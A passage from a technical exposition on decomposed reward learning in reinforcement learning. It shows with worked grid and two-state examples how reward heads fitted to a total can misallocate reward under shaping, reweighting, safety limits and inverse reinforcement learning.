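$$\sum_i w_i\big(\gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)\big) = \gamma\Phi_w(s') - \Phi_w(s), \qquad \Phi_w = \sum_i w_i\Phi_i.$$

The potentials $\Phi_i$ add up to zero, but their weighted sum $\Phi_w$ is generally not zero, so the reweighted reward differs from the one the engineer wanted. The difference is a shaping term, so it doesn't change the optimal policies, whatever the weights are. The same is true of constant offsets in tasks that never end.

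With an action-dependent reallocation, the error $\sum_i w_i z_i$ depends on how unequal the weights are. Because the $z_i$ add up to zero, subtracting the same number from every weight leaves the error unchanged. For two heads, the error is $(w_1 - w_2)z_1$, so for a given $z_1$ its size is proportional to the difference between the weights.

In the two-state example, where the only true reward is 1 for moves to A, suppose again that head 1's output for moves to B is 2 too high and head 2's is 2 too low. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the weighted sum is $w_1$ for a move to A and $2w_1 - 2w_2$ for a move to B. The new agent still goes to A as long as $w_1$ is less than $2w_2$, so an engineer who tested only modest changes to the weights would see nothing wrong. When $w_1$ is greater than $2w_2$, the agent goes to B and stays there, although no true component rewards B.

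This bonus for B did not appear in the total because head 2 cancelled it exactly. When the weights are unequal, the agent can collect it. Bahrpeyma recalls a classic case of an agent collecting the wrong reward, in which a simulated cyclist given a bonus for progress learned to ride in circles and never reached the goal. A designer added that bonus on purpose, but learned heads can contain such a bonus without anyone having written it.

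### Episodes that end

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when an episode ends, there is no next step to cancel the last potential. Bahrpeyma's general condition for this to be harmless is that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. Skalse and colleagues require terminal potentials to be zero, which meets this condition. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that zero terminal potentials also work when episodes end in different states and at different times.

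Some methods deliberately break the condition that terminal potentials be zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with the finding that nonzero terminal potentials can alter the optimal policy, but keeps them in its method to speed up learning. A designer can make that trade-off because they control the potential. Learned heads may contain terminal potentials that nobody chose, and these cannot be detected from the total.

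A constant offset can mislead an agent that maximises one head, as the avoided treasure in the previous section showed. It can also mislead an agent that reweights the heads. Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The goal component gives a reward of 10 on arrival. The short route takes 2 steps and has a total safety penalty of 1.5, and the long route takes 5 steps and has no penalty. After training on the total, the goal head is 1.5 too high on every step and the safety head is 1.5 too low.

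| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2 | 5 |
| True goal return | 10 | 10 |
| True safety return | −1.5 | 0 |
| Goal head's return | 13 | 17.5 |
| Safety head's return | −4.5 | −7.5 |
| Total, true or learned | 8.5 | 10 |
| True value with safety weight 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Learned value with safety weight 2 | 4 | 2.5 |

The heads fit the total on every step, and at the original weights they correctly favour the long route. When the engineer doubles the safety weight, the true values favour the long route even more strongly, with 10 for the long route and 7 for the short one. The learned heads instead give 2.5 for the long route and 4 for the short one, so an agent trained on them takes the short, more dangerous route. This happens for any safety weight above 1.5. Each extra step adds 1.5 in the goal head and subtracts 1.5 in the safety head, so doubling the safety weight gives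 the agent a net penalty of 1.5 for each extra step.

Writing this offset as shaping without a discount would require the potential to change by 1.5 on every step, for a total of 3 over the short route and 7.5 over the long one. The leftover term therefore depends on the agent's route, and the condition rules this out.

Explanations of the agent's choice also fail here. The agent prefers the long route because it truly scores 1.5 higher on safety and the same on the goal. The heads instead give it −3 for safety and +4.5 for the goal, so a reader would conclude that the agent accepted more danger to get a better result.

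If every episode had the same length, the offset would add the same amount to every route and so would not change which policy is best. Shaping still could, because when a fixed time limit stops the episode, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi_i(s_T)$ depends on where the agent is at that point. In the two-state example, suppose head 1 has a potential of 2 in B and 0 in A. On the last step from A, moving to B gives $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ and staying gives 1, so the best policy for the head ends in B, even though the true component gives no reward for that move.

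### Dropping a component

Dropping a component means giving it a weight of zero. An engineer might want to do this after finding that a helper reward dominates the agent's decisions. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards for velocity and distance to the pad governed almost all the agent's decisions, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Their environment supplied each component separately, so an engineer could have removed the shaping rewards and known exactly what was left.

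When the heads are learned from the total, removing head $j$ leaves the sum of the true remaining components minus the error $z_j$. If that error is a shaping term, the optimal policies are still correct. If not, the dropped component may remain in the other heads. In the extreme case where each head in the Monster-Treasure example is half the total reward, removing the monster head leaves half the total. Halving a reward doesn't change its optimal policies, so the agent avoids the monster exactly as before. Likewise, removing the treasure head leaves an agent that still looks for treasure.

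In the two-route task, offsets are enough to make the safety head favour the wrong route. An agent trained on that head alone takes the short route, because the head assigns it −4.5 and the long route −7.5, even though the true safety component favours the long route.

### Setting a limit on one component

A safety requirement is often a limit, such as letting the agent pursue the total reward only while its expected safety return stays above −1. Enforcing the limit requires the actual value of the safety return, so this use fails even for the reallocations that don't affect explanations or reweighting.

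Suppose the task never ends, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the safety head is 0.2 too high on every step. Its return is then 2 too high. Requiring the head's return to be at least −1 only requires the true component's return to be at least −3, so the agent may do three times as much damage as the engineer intended. If the head were too low instead, the limit would be too strict, and perhaps no policy could meet it. Shaping moves the limit by $\Phi_i(s_0)$, which may differ between starting states.

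A relative limit, which requires the new policy's safety return to be no worse than the current policy's from the same starting state, is more robust. Shaping adds the same amount to both returns, as do offsets in an endless task, so the comparison remains correct. The comparison fails when episode lengths vary, as in the two-route task, where the safety head makes the short route look 3 better than the long one although it is 1.5 worse.

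A fixed penalty weight on the safety head avoids the threshold. This is a form of reweighting, so it remains valid under shaping. But if an engineer tunes the weight until the head's return meets a fixed limit, the ambiguity affects the result again.

### Reading a head as "how safe is this?"

Every kind of reallocation invalidates the most tempting use of the components, which is reading the safety head's Q-value as a measure of danger. An offset that adds 10 to every value, like the one in the previous section, would give a state a Q-value of +5 when its true expected safety return is −5.

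In an endless task, an offset keeps states in the right order because it raises all their values equally. Shaping can change the order because $\Phi_i(s)$ varies between states. In the two-state example, the true component 1 is worth 10 from either state under its best policy, but the shaped head gives 9 from A and 10 from B. If this component measured safety, B would look safer than A even though the two are equally safe. If a monitor raises an alarm when a head's value falls below a threshold, shaping could cause false alarms in safe states and missed alarms in dangerous ones.

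Some debugging checks depend on reading components this way. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive Q-values for Lunar Lander penalties that can only be negative, such as the one for velocity. They traced the fault to the Adam optimiser, which could produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues used a similar sign check on the crash penalty. In both cases the environment supplied the penalties, so a positive value had to be an error. A head that learned from the total could have a positive value just because of an offset. At Juozapaitis and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, an offset of only 0.1 per step adds up to 10.

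The table gives the result for each use. The first two columns cover reallocations that keep each component's ranking of actions, and the other two cover reallocations that may change it. The total is not enough to determine which column applies to a given model.

| Use | Constant offset, endless task | Shaping, with zero potential in terminal states | Constant offset, episode length depends on actions | Other action-dependent reallocation |
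|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the total | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Reward difference and minimal sufficient explanations | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Optimal policy after reweighting or dropping a component | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Limit relative to another policy from the same start | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Fixed limit on a component's return | Off by a constant | Off by an amount that depends on the starting state | Off by an amount that depends on episode length | Can change arbitrarily |
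| Ranking states by a head's value | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Reading a head's value as a level of safety | Off by a constant | Off by an amount that depends on the state | Off by an amount that depends on the steps remaining | Can change arbitrarily |

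## What if the total itself is known only from returns, comparisons or behaviour?

The previous sections assumed that the model receives the total reward at every step, but many data sets contain less. A game may give only a final score, a judge may say only which of two episodes went better, and a recording of an expert at work usually contains no rewards. The total itself is then partly unknown, which adds to the uncertainty about the components.

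Let $R'$ be any total reward that fits such data as well as the true total $R$. The heads fit whenever they add up to some such $R'$, so their errors $z_i$ no longer have to cancel. They only have to satisfy

$$\sum_i z_i = R' - R.$$

Better data leave fewer candidates for $R'$. At best only $R$ remains, and then the errors must cancel, as in the earlier sections. No data computed from the total can do better. Skalse and colleagues prove that any change to a reward that preserves some quantity also preserves everything that can be computed from that quantity. A zero-sum reallocation preserves $R$, so it also preserves every return, comparison and expert policy that $R$ gives rise to.

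### Adding over steps and adding over components

A return and a total reward are both sums, but only the terms of a return can be separated by collecting more varied trajectories. Take a chain of two states with a single action. The agent starts in $s_0$, moves to $s_1$, and then the episode ends. The true rewards are 1 in $s_0$ and 2 in $s_1$, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the return is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. Someone who sees only this return knows that

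$$r(s_0) + 0.9\,r(s_1) = 2.8,$$

which the pairs (1, 2), (2.8, 0) and (−0.8, 4) all satisfy. A single episode that starts in $s_1$ settles the matter. Its return is 2, so $r(s_1) = 2$ and therefore $r(s_0) = 1$.

Now let each reward be the sum of two heads. There are four unknowns. The two episodes give $g_1(s_0) + g_2(s_0) = 1$ and $g_1(s_1) + g_2(s_1) = 2$. A third episode adds no new equation, because every return contains both heads at the same state with the same discount.

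In general, let $M$ be the matrix with one row per trajectory and one column per input, where each entry is the discounted number of times the trajectory visits the input. The returns determine the total reward if and only if the columns of $M$ are linearly independent. With $K$ heads, the matrix becomes $[M\; M \cdots M]$. Repeating columns doesn't raise the rank, so with $N$ inputs the rank is at most $N$, but there are $KN$ unknowns.

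Recovering a function of single inputs from one number per group of inputs is called learning from aggregate observations. Suppose the number is the group's mean and the inputs are independent draws. Among groups of size $n$ whose first member is $x$, the average observed mean is

$$\frac{f(x) + (n-1)\mu}{n},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average of $f$. The data also reveal $\mu$, so we can solve for $f(x)$. If the data contain only rankings, adding a constant to $f$ changes nothing, so they determine $f$ up to a constant at best.

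The environment's dynamics determine which states can follow which, and some changes to the reward cancel along every path they allow.

### What whole-episode returns determine

Skalse and colleagues show that the returns of all possible trajectories from the start states determine the reward on every reachable transition, up to potential shaping with a potential that is zero in all start states. They call this zero-initial shaping.

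To see why, suppose that $R$ and $R'$ give the same return to every trajectory from a start state. Take a state $s$ that the agent can reach in $n$ steps, and write $G$ and $G'$ for returns under the two rewards. For a path $\zeta$ from a start state to $s$ and any continuation $\xi$ from $s$,

$$G(\zeta) + \gamma^n G(\xi) = G'(\zeta) + \gamma^n G'(\xi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad G(\xi) - G'(\xi) = \frac{G'(\zeta) - G(\zeta)}{\gamma^n}.$$

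The right-hand side does not depend on the continuation, so the return under $R$ minus the return under $R'$ is the same for every continuation from $s$. Call this difference $\Phi(s)$. It is zero in a start state, and comparing the continuations from $s$ and from the next state $s'$ gives $R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In the chain, $\Phi(s_1) = 2$ turns the true rewards (1, 2) into (2.8, 0).

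If episodes can start in any state, the potential must be zero everywhere and the returns determine the total. If they always start in the same state, the potential only has to be zero there. Suppose the treasure in the 5×5 grid doesn't move, the game never ends, and the agent and the monster can each reach every cell. Then there are 625 reachable states and 624 free potential values, in addition to the numbers that are free because reward can be moved between heads without changing the total.

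Restricting the total to depend on the state alone can remove this freedom. The shaping term must then be the same for every state that can follow $s$, so $\Phi$ must be equal in all of them. If the agent and the monster may both stay where they are, $s$ can follow itself, so $\Phi$ has the same value in $s$ as in every state that can come next. Since $\Phi = 0$ in the start state, it is then zero in every reachable state. Returns from a single start state then determine the total, but not how it is divided among the heads.

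Returns of fragments also determine the total, because a fragment can start in any possible state and have any length, including a single step. If all the fragments have the same length, their returns may not determine the total. For example, on the chessboard described earlier, where the agent alternates between dark and light cells, adding 1 on dark cells and subtracting 1 on light cells doesn't change the undiscounted return of any two-step fragment. Skalse and colleagues leave open what the returns of fragments of restricted length determine in general.

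Each head can therefore have its own potential $\Phi_i$, and the potentials now have to add up to zero only in the start states, rather than in every state. This extra freedom cannot change which actions are best for the total, but it can move reward between the steps of an episode.

### Methods that spread a return over the steps

Learning is slow when the reward arrives only at the end of an episode, so several methods redistribute the return over the episode's steps. RUDDER trains a network to predict the final return as the episode unfolds and uses each change in the prediction as the reward for that step. Randomized return decomposition instead fits a per-step reward function. It sums the predicted rewards for a random subset of the steps, scales the sum up to the full episode, and compares the result with the return.

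We can try both ideas on the chain, ignoring discounting so that the return is always 3. A predictor that starts at 0 jumps to 3 at $s_0$, because nothing later is uncertain, so it gives a reward of 3 in $s_0$ and 0 in $s_1$. The randomized method, drawing one step at a time, compares 3 with either $2r(s_0)$ or $2r(s_1)$, and its loss is smallest when both rewards are 1.5. The true rewards are 1 and 2. All three pairs add up to 3, and they differ from one another by zero-initial shaping.

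Adding an equal number of episodes that start in $s_1$ would determine the rewards, as before. The randomized method, still drawing one step at a time, would be biased and converge to 1.5 and about 1.67, because its loss penalises uneven rewards within an episode.

These methods can still help an agent learn a good policy, since shaping does not change the best policy and giving the reward earlier may speed up learning. But the redistributed rewards don't identify which step earned the return. A return predictor's output also depends on the policy that generated its training data, because a state's predicted return depends on what the agent usually does next.

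Zero-initial shaping offers a quick test of any claim that a method recovers the true step rewards from returns. The test adds a shaping term to the true reward, using a potential that is zero in the start states. If the resulting reward satisfies all of the method's assumptions, the claim is false.

Methods based on causal models, for example, often assume that the reward depends on only a few state variables and that none of their effects cancel by accident. In the chain, the only state variable is the agent's position. The rewards (3, 0) depend on it just as (1, 2) do, so these assumptions don't exclude the shaped reward. They can exclude a potential that depends on a variable the true reward ignores, because the shaping term would generally make the reward depend on that variable too.

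### Comparisons between trajectories

Instead of scoring trajectories, a judge may compare them in pairs. A common model of a judge who sometimes makes mistakes sets the probability of preferring $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$ at

$$\frac{e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}}{e^{\beta G(\zeta_1)} + e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The logarithm of the odds is $\beta\big(G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1)\big)$, so the frequency of each answer reveals how far apart the two returns are.

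Skalse and colleagues prove that if the judge compares fragments of any length, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. Their proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. For example, if $\beta = 1$ and the judge prefers a step onto the treasure to the empty fragment in 88% of comparisons, the reward for that step is $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$.

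Comparisons of whole episodes determine returns only up to a common constant, so the potential must be the same in every start state but doesn't have to be zero there. These results depend heavily on the assumed form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues point out. The results also require $\beta$ to be known. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward gives the same probabilities, so the scale of the reward can't be determined if $\beta$ is unknown.

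A judge who never makes a mistake provides less information, because the answers reveal only the order of the returns. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 2, while another gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The first action is better because it averages 2 and the second averages 1.5. Raising the 3 to 5 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but the second action now averages 2.5 and is the better choice.

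How much the order tells us about the rewards depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues describe one with a single state and two actions, with rewards 1 and $1 + \gamma$. Taking the second action once is worth as much as taking the first one twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another of their environments, only one step has a nonzero reward, and any positive value for it gives the same order. If the judge compares whole episodes, exactly which rewards fit the comparisons is an open problem.

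An unknown scale can also distort the components. Suppose the heads only have to add up to some positive multiple of $R$. If the treasure head is $2R_{\text{treasure}} + R_{\text{monster}}$ and the monster head is $R_{\text{monster}}$, their sum is $2R$. This sum has the same optimal policies as $R$, but the treasure head is wrong because it includes the monster reward.

### When comparisons do fix the components

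Comparisons can determine components if each component depends on an attribute of its own. Gérard Debreu and, a few years later, Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved versions of this result in the early 1960s. Suppose that every option consists of attributes $x_1, \dots, x_K$ that can occur in any combination, and that a judge ranks the options by $u_1(x_1) + \dots + u_K(x_K)$. If another set of functions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ gives the same ranking, then

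$$v_i(x_i) = a\,u_i(x_i) + b_i,$$

with a single positive number $a$ for all the components and a separate constant $b_i$ for each. At least two attributes must affect the ranking, and they must vary finely enough for a change in one to offset a change in another.

The proof uses indifference to measure value. Suppose a robot's runs differ in distance covered and energy used, and a judge is indifferent between 10 metres at low energy and 12 metres at high energy, and also between 12 metres at low energy and 15 metres at high energy. The gain in value from 10 to 12 metres must then equal the gain from 12 to 15, since each makes up for the same difference in energy. Repeating this marks out equal steps of value along the distance scale, and a smaller energy difference gives finer steps. Every set of functions that fits the ranking must make these steps equal in value. Distance and energy share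 one scale because the same comparisons measure both.

The Monster-Treasure task shows why the attributes must vary finely. Suppose the treasure is worth $a$ and the monster $-b$, and a judge ranks the four possible situations. With the true values of 2 and −2, the judge is indifferent between meeting both objects and meeting neither, so $a = b$ and only the scale remains unknown. If the treasure were worth 3, the judge would rank treasure alone first, then both, then neither, then the monster alone. Every pair with $a > b > 0$ gives this ranking, so values of 10 and −1 would fit it as well as 3 and −2.

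Both components also depend on the agent's cell, so they do not have separate attributes. Even if the rewards varied finely, comparisons within one cell would determine each component only up to a constant, which could differ from cell to cell.

### What an expert's behaviour determines

Suppose an expert maximises the return plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times the randomness of its choices, measured by their entropy. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives a formula for every reward that could have produced its policy $\pi$. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state and set

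$$R'(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a].$$

The observed policy is optimal for $R'$, and $v(s)$ is the value of state $s$ to an agent with that reward. So behaviour shows how the actions in a state compare but does not constrain the states' values. Two rewards that fit the observed behaviour differ by an averaged shaping term, as Magnac and Thesmar's theorem requires.

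In the 5×5 grid with four moves, the total has 62,500 values. The policy gives three independent numbers per state, or 46,875 in all, which leaves 15,625 degrees of freedom. In the two-step chain, the expert has only one action, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward.

Experts that always choose a best action reveal even less. Skalse and colleagues show that if we know every optimal action in every state, the reward can still change in any way that keeps those actions optimal and all others worse. We therefore can't tell whether a suboptimal action is slightly worse than the best one or disastrous. If the data are trajectories of such an expert, the rewards in states it never visits only have to be low enough that going there doesn't become optimal.

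If the heads see the next state, demonstrations also cannot rule out the S′-redistribution described earlier, such as adding 3 for one of two equally likely next states and subtracting 3 for the other. This change is no longer harmless if the reward is later used in an environment with different transition probabilities. If the first state now follows with probability 0.7, the expected reward for the action is $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 3 = 1.2$ too high. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the new environment, such redistributions can give the expected reward any value for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

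Returns rule out this redistribution because they depend on which state followed. The Q-function of the total rules out shaping but allows redistribution. Together, returns and the Q-function determine the total on every reachable transition. Any remaining change to the total would have to be a zero-initial shaping term that averages to zero, so $\Phi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a]$ for every action. The largest absolute value of $\Phi$ would then be at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is possible only if $\Phi$ is zero everywhere.

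### Learning from two experts

Observing a second expert with the same reward can separate the immediate reward from the value of future states, if that expert has a different discount factor or faces different dynamics. Each expert gives a version of the formula above with its own unknown values, $v^1$ and $v^2$. Both versions must produce the same reward, so for every action $a$

$$(I - \gamma_1 T_a^1)v^1 - (I - \gamma_2 T_a^2)v^2 = \lambda\log\pi^2(a \mid \cdot) - \lambda\log\pi^1(a \mid \cdot).$$

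Here $T_a^1$ and $T_a^2$ are the transition probability matrices for action $a$ in the two environments, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $|S|$ states, these equations have $2|S|$ unknowns. One combination of them always stays free because no expert's behaviour can reveal a constant offset in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix that stacks the blocks $[\,I - \gamma_1 T_a^1 \;\; I - \gamma_2 T_a^2\,]$ for all actions has rank $2|S| - 1$. This condition can be checked before collecting demonstrations, but only with accurate transition probabilities, since small errors can change the rank.

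When the two experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simpler. The matrix formed by subtracting every other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must have rank $|S| - 1$. In the two-state example, going to A and going to B lead to different states with certainty, so both rows of differences are (1, −1) and the rank is 1, as required.

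The shaping terms from the earlier two-state table confirm this. They change the rewards for A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B by −0.1, −1, +0.9 and 0, which doesn't affect the behaviour of an expert with $\gamma = 0.9$. To leave an expert with $\gamma = 0.5$ unaffected too, the same four changes would have to come from a different potential. The A to A change requires a potential of 0.2 at A, and the B to B change requires a potential of 0 at B. These potentials would change the A to B reward by −0.2 rather than −1, so the second expert would behave differently.

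The Monster-Treasure grid fails the condition however many experts we observe. The monster moves independently of the agent, so its position is an exogenous variable. The same paper proves that with such a variable in the state, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward, even up to a constant. When the total was known, a model could only move a reward that depends only on the monster's and the treasure's positions from one head to the other. With demonstrations alone, it can add that reward to one head without subtracting it from the other. Episode returns would generally reveal the addition, because the added reward would change the return whenever the monster took a different path.

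A known deadline can replace a second expert. Suppose an expert in the two-state example starts in A and takes exactly two steps, and we know that the reward function is the same on both steps and that nothing follows them. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, so the expert's choices reveal the differences in reward between actions in each state. On the first step, the choice between staying and moving also depends on how much better it is to be in one state than the other, so it reveals the remaining difference, which is between the rewards of the two states. The reward is then known up to a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves a general version for known dynamics that allow the expert's actions to vary its path enough.

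Knowing the form of the components helps more. If the total is a weighted sum of $d$ known functions, only the $d$ weights are unknown. In the grid, one function could mark the agent standing on the treasure and another could mark it standing on the monster. A single expert of the kind above, with known $\lambda$, is then enough to recover the weights if the agent can move freely and the monster takes only short steps. This is because changing a weight alters the reward for standing in particular cells, and the agent can choose where to stand.

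Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study weighted sums of this kind, in which the known functions can be hand-designed reward terms. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ expert trajectories. Their error measure excludes changes in the weights along which the training loss is flat, so the error can be small even if some weights are not determined.

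The table shows how much each kind of data leaves undetermined about the total reward. It assumes unlimited data and covers only transitions that can occur in those data.

| Data about the total | What the heads' errors can add up to |
|---|---|
| Reward at every step | Zero |
| Returns of fragments of any length | Zero |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, $\beta$ known | Zero |
| Returns of whole episodes | A shaping term with zero potential in the start states |
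| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes, $\beta$ known | A shaping term with the same potential in all start states |
| Preferences between gambles over whole episodes | The same, plus $(c-1)R$ for any positive $c$ |
| Q-function of one policy | Any change that averages to zero over next states |
| Policy of an expert with an entropy bonus, $\lambda$ known | Any shaping term, plus any change that averages to zero over next states |
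| All optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Two experts that meet the rank condition, heads that see state and action | A constant |

### Separating a state reward from a shaping term

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Fu and colleagues, tries to remove the shaping ambiguity by learning the shaping term as a separate head. It gives each transition the score

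$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

in which $g$ is meant to be the reward and $h$ a potential. A classifier built from this score learns to tell the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent, and the agent learns to make its own transitions look like the expert's. The classifier's output is $e^f/(e^f + \pi(a \mid s))$, where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy. If training succeeds completely, the agent behaves exactly like the expert and the classifier outputs ½ everywhere, so $f = \log\pi(a \mid s)$.

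Kang (2026) emphasises in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this score contains nothing beyond the expert's action probabilities. Any further information has to come from the form of the split.

Suppose two pairs, $(g, h)$ and $(g', h')$, give the same score, and let $d = h - h'$. Then

$$g(s) - g'(s) = d(s) - \gamma d(s').$$

The left-hand side depends only on $s$, so $d$ must have the same value in every state that can follow $s$. Call two states linked if some state can lead to both, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, $d$ is constant, so $g$ is determined up to a constant.

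*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* uses this property to correct an imprecise condition on the available actions in Fu and colleagues' result. For deterministic transitions, linked states are necessary and sufficient. With random transitions, the same holds if the actions in each state give at least as many linearly independent sets of transition probabilities as there are possible next states. The Monster-Treasure grid with a randomly moving monster doesn't meet this requirement, because no action affects where the monster goes.

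Kang lists four conditions for the method to recover the reward: the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. In the two-state example, the true reward violates the first condition because it is 1 for every step that ends in A. The method can still fit the expert perfectly with $h(A) = 1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ and $h(B) = 0$, which gives $g(A) \approx 1.11$ and $g(B) = 0$. The recovered reward would then be for being in A, up to a constant, whereas the designer's reward was for arriving there.

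The split between $g$ and $h$ can be unique because the reward $g$ depends on one state, while the potential $h$ enters the score only as a discounted difference between successive states. If $g$ is replaced with the sum of a treasure head and a monster head that both see the whole state, the split between those two heads is not unique, since any function of the state can be added to one and subtracted from the other without changing the sum.

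## When does limiting what each component can see make the split unique?

A treasure reward should not depend on the monster's position, so a designer can leave that position out of the treasure head's inputs. This rules out every split in which the treasure head's output changes when only the monster moves, including the half-and-half split and the split with everything in one head. Which splits remain depends on which inputs the heads share and which combinations of inputs occur in the data.

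### Heads with separate inputs

Suppose head $f$ sees only a variable $p$, head $g$ sees only a variable $q$, and the data contain the total $f(p) + g(q)$ for every pair of values. If another two heads, $f'$ and $g'$, fit the same totals, then for every pair

$$f'(p) - f(p) = g(q) - g'(q).$$

The left-hand side depends only on $p$ and the right-hand side only on $q$. Because every pair $(p, q)$ occurs, both sides must equal the same constant $c$. The only other splits are therefore $f + c$ and $g - c$.

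If $p$ and $q$ each take 25 values and two heads both see $p$ and $q$, the split between the heads has 625 free numbers, one for each pair of values. If one head sees only $p$ and the other only $q$, the split has one free number, a constant that can be added to one head and subtracted from the other. With $K$ heads on $K$ separate inputs, $K-1$ such constants stay free, as long as every combination of values occurs.

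### Combinations that never occur

Some combinations of the components' inputs are often missing. For example, a robot's progress component might depend on its speed and its safety component on the ground. The robot drives carefully, so it uses only slow or medium speed on ice and gravel, and only fast or top speed on grass and road. The table shows the total rewards it collects, with the true components in brackets.

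| | Ice (−3) | Gravel (−2) | Grass (−1) | Road (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (1) | −2 | −1 | | |
| Medium (2) | | 0 | | |
| Fast (3) | | | 2 | 3 |
| Top speed (4) | | | | 4 |

The speeds and types of ground form the points of a graph, with a link between any two that occur together. Slow, medium, ice and gravel form one connected part, and fast, top speed, grass and road form another. The errors of the two heads must cancel at every link. If the progress head is 5 too high for slow, the safety head must be 5 too low for ice and gravel, so the progress head must also be 5 too high for medium. An error spreads through its whole connected part but no further, so each part has its own free constant. Here, eight outputs and six equations leave two free constants.

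With an error of 5 in the first part and none in the second, the progress head gives 6, 7, 3 and 4 for the four speeds. These values fit every total in the table, but an agent maximising them would drive at medium speed everywhere. Adding the same offset to all inputs is harmless in an endless task, but this offset depends on the speed, which the robot chooses.

Totals missing within a part can be computed from the observed ones. For example, medium speed on ice must give $0 + (-2) - (-1) = -1$ under every split that fits. The total for driving slowly on the road is 1 under the true components and 6 under the wrong ones, so observing it once would link the two parts and remove a free constant. More data could not do this when both heads saw everything, and here it does so only if it includes combinations that a careful policy avoids.

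Links between values guarantee a unique split, up to constant shifts, only when there are two heads. With three heads, if the third variable always has the same value as the first, any function of the first variable can be moved from the first head to the third without changing the sum. This is true even if every value is linked to every other through the second variable. In general, the number of independent ways to change the head outputs without changing the sum is the number of outputs minus the rank of a matrix with one row for each combination of values in the data and one column for each output.

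Continuous inputs rarely repeat exactly. A thousand readings in which no speed or temperature repeats form a thousand separate parts, each with its own constant, so the data alone do not constrain the split on those readings. We can compare a head's outputs across readings only if we also assume that the heads vary smoothly. If they are continuous and the possible inputs fill a connected region of the plane, the split is unique up to one constant. Inputs that lie on a curve are not enough, because if temperature always rises in step with speed, any function of speed is also a function of temperature.

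### A shared input in the grid

The treasure component depends on the agent's cell $x$ and the treasure's cell $t$, and the monster component depends on $x$ and the monster's cell $m$. Suppose each head sees only its own two variables and all 15,625 states occur. While the agent stays in one cell, only $t$ and $m$ vary, and each belongs to a single head. The argument for separate inputs then applies within that cell, and the heads can differ from the true components only by a constant. That constant may be different in every cell, so the splits that fit are

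$$R_{\text{treasure}}(x,t) + c(x), \qquad R_{\text{monster}}(x,m) - c(x)$$

for any function $c$. This leaves 25 free numbers instead of 15,625. If both heads also saw the agent's move, $c$ could depend on the move as well, and there would be 100.

In every cell, the treasure head must now output exactly 2 more when the treasure is in that cell than when it is elsewhere, but the total does not determine how much each head outputs just for being in the cell.

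This remaining freedom can still distort behaviour because the agent chooses its cell. If $c$ is 3 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that maximises the treasure head can collect $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ by standing in the corner for ever, compared with 20 for standing on a treasure that stays put. When the agent can stay in place, a function of its cell is a shaping term only if it is constant, so the other 24 free numbers all change how much better one action is than another.

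Explanations change too. In the earlier example with the treasure on the agent's right and the monster on its left, the true bars for stepping right were both +2. If $c$ is 1 in the left cell and 0 in the right cell, the bars become +1 and +3.

The count of 25 also doesn't show how much depends on the treasure moving between episodes. If the treasure is always in the same cell, its component depends only on $x$, so setting $c$ to −2 in that cell makes the treasure head 0 everywhere and moves the +2 to the monster head. The split with everything in one head is then possible again.

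A designer who knows more can restrict the heads further. Both true components depend only on where the object is relative to the agent. If each head receives only that relative position, it has 81 possible inputs, because the object can be up to four cells away in each direction. The grid is too small for every pair of relative positions to occur, but when the agent is on the treasure, the monster can be at any relative position, and when the agent is on the monster, the treasure can be. These cases link all the inputs, so only one constant is free.

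Restricting what each component can see does not recover the designer's components if the restriction is false. Suppose the designer's treasure component contains half of the collision penalty, so that each component gives −1 for a collision. The total is the same as before, so the restricted heads still fit it perfectly and still assign the whole penalty to the monster component.

### A rule for any choice of inputs

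To find what stays free for other choices of inputs, we can break the total into one term for each subset of the variables. This is the functional ANOVA expansion, named after the analysis of variance in statistics. For the grid it has eight terms:

$$R = R_\varnothing + R_x + R_m + R_t + R_{xm} + R_{xt} + R_{mt} + R_{xmt}.$$

The first term is a constant, and each of the others depends only on the variables in its subscript. Without a further condition the terms aren't unique. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, point out that

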